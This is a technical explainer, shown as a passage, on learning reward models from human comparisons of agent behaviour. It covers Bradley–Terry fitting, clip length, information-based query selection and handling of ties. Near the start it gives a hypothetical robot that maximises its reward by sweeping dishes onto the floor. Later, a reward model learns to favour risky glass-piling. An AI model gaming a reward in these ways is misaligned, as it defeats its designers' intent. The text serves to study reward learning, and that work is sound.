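# Learning reward models from human preferences over trajectories in long-horizon tasks

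## How a reward is learned from compared behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, on a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. A person watches two pieces of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to fit a reward, which is a number that rates each moment of behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most current versions follow the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into chat systems, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes.

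Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but rewards for household jobs are harder to specify. If a programmer gives a robot one point for every object it removes from a dinner table, the robot can earn the maximum reward by sweeping everything onto the floor. The programmer can add rules, such as a penalty for breakages or a requirement to put leftovers in the fridge, but may need a great many of them. A person could demonstrate the job instead, but this is difficult when the robot's body has many joints in unfamiliar places. Judging the robot's behaviour is often easier than writing a formula or giving a demonstration. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person judging to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's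 level but still gives helpful feedback.

Suppose the table-clearing robot acts once a second for ten minutes. At each step it receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of its joints) and takes an action (a command to its motors). Training changes the robot's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H, which here is 600. A *segment* is a contiguous piece of a trajectory, of length L. For example, the twenty seconds in which the robot carries plates to the counter make a segment with L = 20, and a video of them is a *clip*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over all 600 steps, and a *partial return* is the sum over one segment.

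Nobody knows the true rewards. The method produces a *reward model*, a learned function (usually a neural network) that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. The person who compares behaviours is the *rater*, and each pair shown to the rater is a *query*.

### Before 2017

Showing behaviour, asking for a preference and learning from the answer predates the 2017 paper. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tried it on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions by choosing each new demonstration more carefully. The robot showed a whole trajectory, and the expert ranked it against the best one so far. About fifteen rankings were enough on two small problems, a 12-step cancer-dosing simulation and a car that must rock its way up a hill within 1,000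 steps. The "expert" in both was a short program with a fixed criterion, such as which car reached the top soonest, so the experiments did not test how much effort it would take a person to watch a thousand steps.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead showed short runs, reasoning that people can assess them more easily. Both runs in a pair started from the same state and typically lasted 10 steps. A simulated expert preferred whichever run looked more like a hidden target policy. Starting both runs from the same state makes the preference easier to interpret, but it requires a simulator that the experimenter can reset at will. Christiano and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their segments generally begin in different states, which makes a preference harder to interpret but the method far easier to apply.

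### The training loop

With the table-clearing robot in place of the 2017 tasks, the procedure runs like this.

1. The robot acts. Its policy starts out random, so the first trajectories consist mostly of flailing, and the computer records them.
2. The program cuts segments out of those trajectories, pairs them up and sends the pairs to a rater as clips. The rater has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, can't tell. The program stores a tie as half a vote for each side and throws away the "can't tell" answers.
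3. A standard supervised-learning routine adjusts the reward model until its numbers agree with the stored answers as well as possible.
4. The robot goes on practising, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its policy so as to raise the sum of the reward model's scores.
5. The improved policy produces new behaviour, some of it goes to the rater, and the cycle starts again.

In the 2017 system the acting, the asking and the fitting ran in parallel, with each feeding the next. Answers came in fastest at the beginning, including a batch about the untrained agent, and then at a falling rate. They never stopped entirely, because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier clip contained. (When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, some agents learned bizarre behaviour.)

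A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than any rater could grade. Dividing the work between steps 2 and 4 saves human effort because the rater grades only a small fraction of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model extends those judgements to the rest. This is also risky, because most of the reward the agent receives comes from the model's guesses about behaviour that no person has looked at.

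### From an answer to a number

The reward model scores single steps, while the rater only ever says "left" or "right" about whole clips. A *preference model* has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Call the two segments A and B, write r̂ for the reward model, and add up its output over each segment:

$$S(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)$$

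The probability that the rater prefers A is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)}+e^{S(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(A)-S(B))}}$$

Suppose the robot carries two plates to the counter in clip A and pushes a fork around in clip B. The reward model's twenty numbers add up to 3 for A and 1 for B. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 20.1/22.8, or about 0.88. This prediction depends only on the gap between the sums, so sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' points giving the odds of a win.

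Fitting means choosing r̂ so that the answers people actually gave come out as probable. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)}\Big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

where μ records the answer: (1, 0) if the rater chose A, (0, 1) if the rater chose B, and (½, ½) for a tie. If the rater picks the plates, as predicted, this comparison adds −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13 to the loss. If the rater picks the fork, it adds −log 0.12 ≈ 2.13, and training pushes the model hard towards a different view.

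Because S(A) is a plain sum, a surprising answer in favour of B pushes all twenty of A's step scores down equally, and all twenty of B's up. A single answer doesn't show which step decided it, so the model can learn which steps matter only from many answers. Steps with a plate in the gripper keep appearing on the winning side, while steps spent facing the wall appear on both sides. A network that gives similar scores to similar steps gradually comes to score these two kinds differently.

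The formula adds up rewards without discounting later ones, which assumes that the rater doesn't care *when* in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues say that a discounted sum would have been just as reasonable. The formula also doesn't determine the reward's zero point, since adding a constant to every step changes no prediction when both segments have the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before they trained the agent on it.

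Their other adjustment allows for raters' mistakes. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. So they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns P into 0.9·P + 0.05. In the example, 0.88 becomes 0.84, and no prediction can go above 0.95 or below 0.05. With a gap of 10, one wrong answer would add about 10 to the plain loss but adds only about 3 with the allowance, so a few careless answers can't dominate training.

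An assumed 10% chance of answering at random produces only 5% wrong answers. In a user study from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who compared pairs disagreed with the task's true reward 12.8% of the time. The two figures are compatible, though neither determines the other, because some of the disagreements must be close calls, where the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for fairly frequent errors.

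This part of the method has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026) still sums a reward model's output over each segment, applies the Bradley–Terry model to the sums and minimises the cross-entropy.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. They also removed less obvious hints by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and by not ending robot episodes when the robot fell over, since an early ending would reveal that falling is bad. For most tasks, the raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the goal and took three to five seconds per query.

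On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought agents close to the level of agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a program that always prefers the segment with more true reward. On one task, which used a four-legged "ant" robot, people did better than the program. The instructions had asked them to favour an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

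Results on Atari were more uneven. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most games. In the driving game Enduro, they beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, they never got past the first level. The paper describes substantial improvement in Breakout, though not to the level reached by normal training. However, *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind post by three of the same researchers (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists Breakout with Qbert as games where the system "failed to work at all". Every result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

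The best-known result is a backflip, a task with no built-in reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. During training it gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but gave a clumsier flip. They made the comparisons themselves, so the backflip is weaker evidence that non-experts can teach this way than the tasks rated by contractors.

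Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the Atari experiments, for example, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step segments, which cover 275,000 steps, or roughly half a percent of a 50-million-step training run. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of such a run at about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. Because the two costs were so close, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of questions further.

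### Why comparisons and not scores

A rater could instead score each clip out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours like the backflip. They reported this from experience and published no measurements to support it.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact scores. Instead of people, a program supplied either the better of two segments or the exact total reward of each, and the reward model was trained to fit those answers. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes it harder to fit the exact totals than to predict the winner of a pair. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced rewards to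 little more than their sign, this difficulty disappeared. The two kinds of answer gave quite different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

Later studies have found that other kinds of feedback can match or outperform comparisons. A comparison yields one bit and can't express that both clips were terrible. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 people try both rating and comparing clips. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding and less frustrating. But a comparison involves two clips, so they spent slightly less time per clip when comparing. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used only the order of the ratings, not their size. In six simulated environments, their method matched or beat three comparison-based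 methods, even though those methods used twice as many segments for the same number of answers. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback in ten environments and found that other kinds equalled or outdid comparisons.

The last two results used simulated raters, which don't get tired or drift in their standards, so the original worry about scores wasn't tested. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a small study with eight people, where the drift was visible. Participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 grades and often gave different grades to trajectories with similar true returns. Their method handled this better than White and colleagues' did, but the study had no group that made comparisons. The 2017 argument that people compare more consistently than they score therefore remains plausible but poorly tested, and the claim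 that comparisons are also better to learn from holds only for some tasks.

### What a long horizon changes

The clips in the 2017 experiments all lasted one or two seconds, which is long enough to see whether a simulated cheetah is running but too short to see whether a table is being cleared.

Raters need much more time to compare complete trajectories than short clips. Watching two ten-minute trajectories one after the other takes twenty minutes, so 700 comparisons would take about 233 hours. With twenty-second clips, they would take about eight hours. *PAWS* (2026) still uses short, fixed-length segments because people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably.

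Each answer also gives less information per step when the trajectories are longer. Comparing two twenty-step clips gives one bit about 40 step scores, while comparing two full 600-step trajectories gives one bit about 1,200. The rater may have decided because of a single dropped glass, but the loss pushes down the scores of all 600 steps in the losing run equally. Akrour and colleagues had already noted in 2012 that an expert might dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it.

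The formula can be applied to full-length trajectories, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) does so for simulated preferences, summing over all H steps. But if the average gap per step stays the same, the formula predicts more certain preferences as trajectories get longer. If robot A is better than robot B by 0.1 per step on average, twenty steps give a gap of 2 and the familiar 0.88 probability that a rater prefers A. Six hundred steps give a gap of 60, and the formula predicts that raters will almost never disagree or make a mistake, apart from the fixed allowance for random answers. Few people would be that certain after watching twenty minutes of table-clearing.

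Short clips avoid these problems, but they can end before the consequences of an action appear. Suppose that at second 210 the robot saves time by piling the wine glasses on top of the plates, and the pile collapses at second 400. A clip that ends at second 219 shows the robot working quickly and neatly. The contractors in 2017 had explicit instructions for such cases: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A rater who follows that rule will prefer the robot that piles the glasses to a slower one that carries them two at a time, and the reward model will learn to give piling a high score.

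## Choosing pairs whose comparison is informative

A longer clip would have shown the rater the collapsing glasses, and it would also have changed how much the program learned from the rater's answer. The program learns little when two clips are nearly equal in quality, because the rater is guessing, or when one is far better, because the program could have predicted the answer. Useful comparisons lie somewhere in between, and clip length helps determine where a pair falls.

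### The information in one answer

Suppose robot A does better than robot B by the same amount, g, at every step, and a program has to estimate g from a rater's choices between clips of the two. With clips of L steps, the partial returns differ by Lg, so the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance of choosing A at

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-Lg}}$$

Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to g is L(y − p). The *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity, is the average square of that slope. Since y has variance p(1 − p),

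$$I(g)=L^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor L² rewards long clips, because a small gap per step adds up to a visible one. The factor p(1 − p) punishes them. It is largest, at ¼, when the answer is a coin toss, and it shrinks exponentially once the winner is obvious. With g = 0.1, the gap in the earlier table-clearing example, the two factors combine like this (the last column divides by 2L, since the rater watches both clips):

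| Clip length L | Chance of choosing A | Information about g | Information per step watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 34 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 42 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 44 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

After n answers, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI). Reducing it to 0.02 takes roughly 10,000 comparisons of single steps, but only about 60 of 20-step clips. At 100 steps, the worse clip wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred answers would almost certainly all favour A, so we could tell that the gap is large but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.3.

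Clips of about 24 steps give the most information per comparison about the gap per step, and at that length the rater chooses A 92% of the time. If viewing time is the constraint, the best length is about 15 steps. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) puts the peak at 50–50 because it considers information about the *total* difference between two options, which is p(1 − p). Information about the gap per step is L²p(1 − p), since an error of 1 in the total is an error of only 1/L in the gap per step. A longer clip can therefore improve the per-step estimate even as the answer becomes more predictable.

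These numbers depend on the Bradley–Terry model being right, the answers being independent and the rater being equally attentive at every length. If we allow for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues do, the peak moves to about 20 steps and falls from 44 to 27. At 50 steps the information falls from 17 to 1.7, because a rare vote for the worse clip is now probably a random answer. To model inattention, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor β. It finds that the maximum information is proportional to β², so a rater at half attention gives at most a quarter of the maximum from a fully attentive rater.

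The calculation also requires guessing g before collecting the comparisons used to estimate it. The peak is where Lg is about 2.4, so the best clip length L is about 5 steps if g is 0.5 and 240 steps if g is 0.01. g tends to shrink during training as the agent's attempts become more alike, so a clip length that worked early on may later be too short.

A constant gap is the least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that A is better by 0.1 at some steps and worse by 0.1 at others, in random order. Most of the differences cancel, so the typical total grows with √L instead of L. It reaches 2 after about 400 steps instead of 20, which means the answers stay uncertain in much longer comparisons. But each answer also gives less information. Even if the program is told which steps favour which robot and only has to estimate the size of the gap, a 20-step comparison gives about 4 units of information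 instead of 42.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the general formula for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as plates carried or glasses chipped. The information about the weights is the squared difference between the two options' features, times p(1 − p). Two comparisons can therefore be equally close but differ in how informative they are. If the clips are almost identical, the feature difference is near zero and the answer provides almost no information. If A carries more plates while B handles the glasses more gently, the total rewards may be just as close, but the answer helps determine how many plates a chipped glass is worth.

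### What saturation costs over a whole training run

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out what overly predictable answers cost an agent that learns from them. In their setting an attempt of H steps divides into m equal segments, and the agent receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each. The chance of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the segment's partial return, and each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. They measure the *cumulative shortfall*, which is the reward the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy (theory papers call this "regret"). The upper limit that they prove for their algorithm contains the factor

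$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

If H = 100 and r_max = 0.2, one verdict on the whole attempt gives a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while ten verdicts on ten-step segments give e, or about 2.7. The rater watches the same hundred steps in both cases. Du and colleagues also prove that on some tasks every algorithm's shortfall must grow at nearly this exponential rate. Their lower bound also contains a factor of √m, where m is the number of segments, but going from one segment to ten raises that factor only from 1 to about 3.2, while the exponential factor falls about 8,000-fold.

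This happens because of the p(1 − p) in the previous calculation. A hundred steps with a reward of 0.2 each give a partial return of 20, at which the model predicts one thumbs-down in about 485 million. A slightly worse attempt, with a return of 19, also gets a thumbs-up practically every time. Ten steps give a return of at most 2. At 2, the model still predicts a thumbs-down 12% of the time, and a slightly worse segment gets noticeably more thumbs-downs.

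If the agent instead receives each segment's total reward as a noisy number, m hardly matters. More segments bring more observations, but each covers less behaviour, and the two effects cancel when estimating the return of a whole attempt. The large shortfall with long segments therefore comes from reducing each answer to one bit. Simulations matched both results. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the shortfall under thumbs-up feedback rose very steeply as m fell from 20 to 1, while under numerical feedback it stayed almost flat. The simulated feedback followed the same logistic rule as the proofs, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't show whether people's answers saturate this sharply.

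*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to tasks with too many states to list. It assumes that rewards and the environment's responses are linear in a set of known features, and finds the same exponential factor in both the upper and the lower limit. The algorithm can also cut each attempt into segments of unequal length after seeing what happened in it. A segment of length ℓ then adds about e^(ℓ·r_max) to a sum under a square root, so one long segment can dominate the sum. In the example above, replacing ten segments of 10 steps with one of 55 and nine of 5 makes this term about 25 times as large.

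Equal segments therefore give the best guarantee for a fixed number of cuts. They also gave the smallest shortfall in Liu and colleagues' simulations, where 24-step attempts were cut into four or six pieces. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer algorithm could do better with unequal cuts. Their model also leaves out any benefit from cutting where one subtask ends and the next begins, which might make a clip easier for a person to follow.

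### Choosing a suitable opponent

Both papers deal with ratings of single segments, and their theorems don't transfer directly to pairs. But the logistic curve is also flat at its ends for comparisons, so the difference between the two partial returns must stay small. That difference can be twice the size of either return if a very good segment is compared with a very bad one, but it can also be small when both returns are large. Segments with returns of 20 and 19 would each get a thumbs-up almost always, whereas a rater who compares them should prefer the better one 73% of the time. A program that asks for comparisons can therefore avoid saturation without shortening the segments, by pairing ones of similar quality.

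Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this into a guarantee for language models that learn from preferences during training, in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The bounds in earlier guarantees grew exponentially with R_max, the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the compared responses are chosen. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current model with one from a fixed starting model. Once the current model is clearly better, even its mediocre responses win nearly every comparison, so the results no longer show how to improve it.

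The remedy is to replace the opponent in stages. The model trains against a fixed opponent, then the trained model becomes the next opponent, and this repeats about R_max times. Each stage needs to improve on the last by only a constant amount, so no stage depends on distinguishing between two responses that both beat the opponent almost every time. The number of comparisons then grows with the seventh power of R_max instead of exponentially. At R_max = 20, the seventh power is still larger, at 1.3 billion compared with about half a billion for e²⁰. The advantage appears at larger values of R_max, and the result is mainly valuable for showing that exponential growth can be avoided.

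An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supports the diagnosis. The distribution of rewards barely moved between the second and third rounds of training when half of the compared responses came from the starting model, but it kept shifting when all of them came from the current model. The win rates against the starting model were 89% and 91%, so the difference barely showed in tests against that weak opponent. Another model supplied the preferences, and the comparisons were between single responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about human preferences over long trajectories.

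Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) compare whole trajectories in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. Their program keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and over how the environment responds to actions. For each query, it draws two samples from that distribution, works out the best policy for each, and asks the rater to compare one full trajectory from each policy. Both policies are therefore plausible candidates for the best policy given the answers so far. As answers accumulate, bad candidates drop out and the trajectories become more evenly matched, which should delay saturation even with full trajectories. However, the theory requires finite sets of states and actions, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

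### Random choice, disagreement and information gain

Most systems have far more candidate pairs than raters can judge, and the simplest rule is to choose among them at random. Christiano and colleagues tried to improve on this by training three reward models, each on a different random resample of the raters' answers. For each query, they drew ten candidate pairs, had each model predict the winner, and kept the pair on which the predictions varied most. They called the rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice.

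Choosing pairs by disagreement is still a sound idea, because it distinguishes two situations in which a single model would make the same prediction. Suppose the program gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that its owner values speed more and that its owner values care more. For a fast, careless clip against a slow, careful one, the speed hypothesis predicts that the owner picks the fast clip with probability 0.88, and the care hypothesis predicts 0.12. For two almost identical clips, both hypotheses predict 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy sampling, which looks only for predictions near 0.5, can't choose between them, even though only the owner's answer to the first would help show which hypothesis is right.

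*Expected information gain* makes the distinction exact. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\omega)\big]$$

Here H is entropy in bits, and ω is a possible reward function. In the example, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit for both queries. An owner who knows which quality matters is uncertain by about 0.53 bits about the fast and slow clips, so that query gains 0.47 bits. For the near-identical clips, the owner's uncertainty is 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which assigns each question a cost and ends the questioning when no remaining question's gain exceeds its cost.

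They developed the method because a popular alternative, *volume removal*, has a flaw. Volume removal looks for the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions, and they proved that a pair of identical trajectories achieves the maximum score. In practice, the search usually settles on two trajectories that differ but are still hard to choose between. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

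In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants answered 15 questions from each method, some of them about a physical robot. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and information gain avoided this. But volume removal is a weak baseline, and random choice is the more important comparison. In the user study of *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), trajectories learned from information-gain queries were 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating as those learned from random queries, a borderline significant result (p ≈ 0.05).

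*LEMUR* (2026) found even less to gain from selection, though it used entropy sampling, the weaker rule. With the number of queries and the segment length fixed, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large improved performance only modestly over random choice. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered considerably more. This fits the calculation above, where going from one step to twenty multiplies the information by about 170, a larger gain than choosing among similar pairs is likely to give.

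Selection can also do harm if the answers are consistently biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses queries answered by an AI judge, a language model that takes the rater's place. The judge's errors may balance out over an ordinary sample, but active selection changes the sample. For instance, a judge that overrates speed might do little damage if fast clips are careful as often as careless. If the program keeps pairing fast, careless clips with slow, careful ones, the error pushes the reward model in the same direction every time. The paper therefore argues for accounting for the judge's errors when choosing queries, since correcting them on an ordinary sample isn't enough.

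### Pairs that people can tell apart

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is hard only when the two clips have similar rewards. People also struggle when the clips look alike or when little happens in them. *SENIOR* (2025) points out that uncertainty-based rules can select clips in which the robot barely moves, because the reward models' predictions for them are uncertain. People are also unsure how to judge such clips and may choose the wrong one. The SENIOR method prefers pairs with plenty of motion in clearly different directions.

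In *DAPPER* (2025), people judged which of two robot behaviours came closer to a stated target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference passed a threshold. This suggests that people who can abstain do so mostly when they would otherwise have guessed.

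*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on ambiguous queries. It used a simulated teacher that refuses to answer when two partial returns are too close. On four tasks, a method that selects pairs by disagreement got answers to only 13–32% of its queries, compared with 36–50% for a plain baseline. Yet the disagreement method produced the better policies on all nine tasks in the main benchmark. Either the few answers it got were more useful, or its success came from another difference, such as averaging several reward models. Either way, the share of queries answered is by itself a poor measure of a selection rule.

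CLARIFY learns which pairs are likely to be clear. It trains a network that maps each segment to a point, moving two points apart if the teacher could choose between the segments and together if the teacher couldn't. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and uses disagreement to choose among them. This raised the share of answerable queries to 47–76%. In a small trial with human raters on a simulated walking robot (three runs of 100 answers each), people could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries, against 53% for the disagreement method, and their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time, against 67%. The resulting policies had an average return of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with the disagreement method.

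Mu and colleagues also went further and asked only about the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They suggest that the queries had become too similar. Saturation may also have contributed, since the reward model can often already predict the winner of the clearest pairs.

When a rule scores pairs one at a time, the twenty highest-scoring pairs may all give much the same information. Shen and colleagues address this by scoring the whole batch. They add up the Fisher information matrices of its pairs and choose the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which is close to zero if every pair tests the same combination of features. In a comparison of eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, rules from this family performed best and most stably. That comparison again used single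 responses, and nobody seems to have run a similarly broad test with people watching long trajectories.

### Ties and "can't tell"

Raters will have no preference between the clips in some pairs, however carefully a program chooses the pairs. The 2017 system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which trains the model to give both clips the same total reward and so moves a prediction of 0.88 back towards 0.5. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties carry significant information as long as they aren't too common. In Atari games with rare rewards, for example, two clips in which nobody scores train the model to give neither any credit.

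Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip assumes more than most raters intend, though. A person who presses "tie" may mean only that any difference was too small to see. Bıyık and colleagues therefore make "About Equal" a third possible answer with its own probability. A common model for such an answer uses a threshold δ. If D is A's sum minus B's, the rater picks A with probability logistic(D − δ), picks B with probability logistic(−D − δ), and otherwise declares a tie. With δ = 1, the probability of a tie is 0.46 when D is 0, 0.22 when D is 2 and 0.04 when D is 4. Under this model, a tie makes a small difference more likely but doesn't require it to be zero.

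If two clips really are equal and the rater is forced to choose, the guesses will split evenly over many such pairs, and the model will still learn that the clips' total rewards are close, though more slowly than from ties. But raters may also guess because a camera angle is confusing or their attention lapses. Those guesses also split evenly, and from them the model wrongly learns that a good clip and a bad one are worth the same. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that a single comparison doesn't contain enough information to estimate both the reward difference and the rater's attention, so it can't distinguish these cases.

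This is a good reason to keep "equal" and "can't tell" as separate buttons, and to leave "can't tell" answers out of the reward model's training, as the 2017 system did. CLARIFY also leaves out pairs that the teacher finds too similar to judge, but uses them to train the network that chooses the next questions.

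## Choosing how much behaviour to show

Some "can't tell" answers come from clips that are too short to follow. A rater who sees half a second of the table-clearing robot may not know whether it is picking up a fork or putting one down. Longer clips give more context, but the rater can judge fewer of them in an hour.

### What raters needed in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tried single frames in place of clips on their simulated robot tasks. People compared clips almost as fast as still frames, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons of single frames. In general, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look much alike, so the second half of a clip partly repeats the first. (The earlier information calculation gives the same pattern for clips of about 15 to 24 steps.)

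The researchers also found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while the time to judge longer clips grew roughly in proportion to their length. They tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun. Shortening clips further saves little time, because raters spend most of their time working out what is happening. Beyond that length, each extra second of video adds about as much judging time as the last but less information.

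The paper therefore used clips of 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) for the robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari. It gives no timings for the other lengths.

That length may have been wrong for Qbert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the agents trained on human answers may have got stuck on the first level because short Qbert clips can be confusing and difficult to evaluate. This explanation is supported by the agents that learned from a program's comparisons of clips of the same length. The program could see the true score, and those agents eventually nearly matched normal training. The clips therefore contained enough information to learn from, but people may not have been able to use it. However, the human answers also had other problems,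 such as disagreements between contractors, and the paper reports no run with longer Qbert clips, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### A pilot study for a new task

The 2017 rule is easy to apply to another task. For the table-clearing robot, a pilot study could go like this.

1. Record attempts by several policies, from the early flailing to the best one available.
2. Choose 100 pairs of moments from these recordings, and cut clips of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds around each moment.
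3. Show the two clips of a pair side by side, with the lengths in random order. Two raters judge each pair at each length, and nobody sees the same pair twice.
4. Record each answer, including "can't tell", and the time it took.
5. Plot the median time against clip length and find where the curve becomes a straight line.

Suppose the line 4 + 1.1L, where L is the clip length in seconds, fits the results for the three longest clip lengths (the numbers are invented).

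| Clip length (seconds) | Median time to answer (seconds) | Time predicted by the line | Answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6.2 | 327 |
| 5 | 12 | 9.5 | 300 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 240 |
| 20 | 26 | 26 | 138 |
| 40 | 48 | 48 | 75 |

The rule gives a clip length of 10 seconds. Two-second clips would yield only 36% more answers per hour, and each clip would show a fifth as much behaviour. The whole pilot takes about six hours of rating.

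Answer times don't measure the quality of the answers, so the pilot should also compare how often the two raters agree at each length. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a small one. The pilot could also show new raters the same pairs with the recordings continued to the end of the attempt. If raters prefer the clip of the robot piling up glasses at 10 seconds but prefer the other clip once they see the pile collapse, 10 seconds is too short for that pair, however quickly people answered. Frequent reversals would justify overruling the timing rule.

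If two clip lengths still look reasonable, the fairest way to compare them is to use the same amount of rater time for each, fit a reward model to each set of answers, and check which model better predicts people's choices between complete attempts. Collecting the same *number* of answers for each length would favour the longer clips, since they take more time to watch.

### Guessing what happens after the clip

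A rater who watches the robot pile up glasses may foresee the collapse and vote against the clip, even if it ends before the glasses fall. To model this, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume in *SP3O* that a rater scores a segment by adding up its rewards, then adding a guess about how well the same policy will do afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a guess made at the last of L steps has weight γ^(L−1) and matters less in longer segments.

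Longer segments also mean fewer segments, if the rater watches a fixed number of steps. Assmus and colleagues work out the trade-off for estimating a policy's average segment score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

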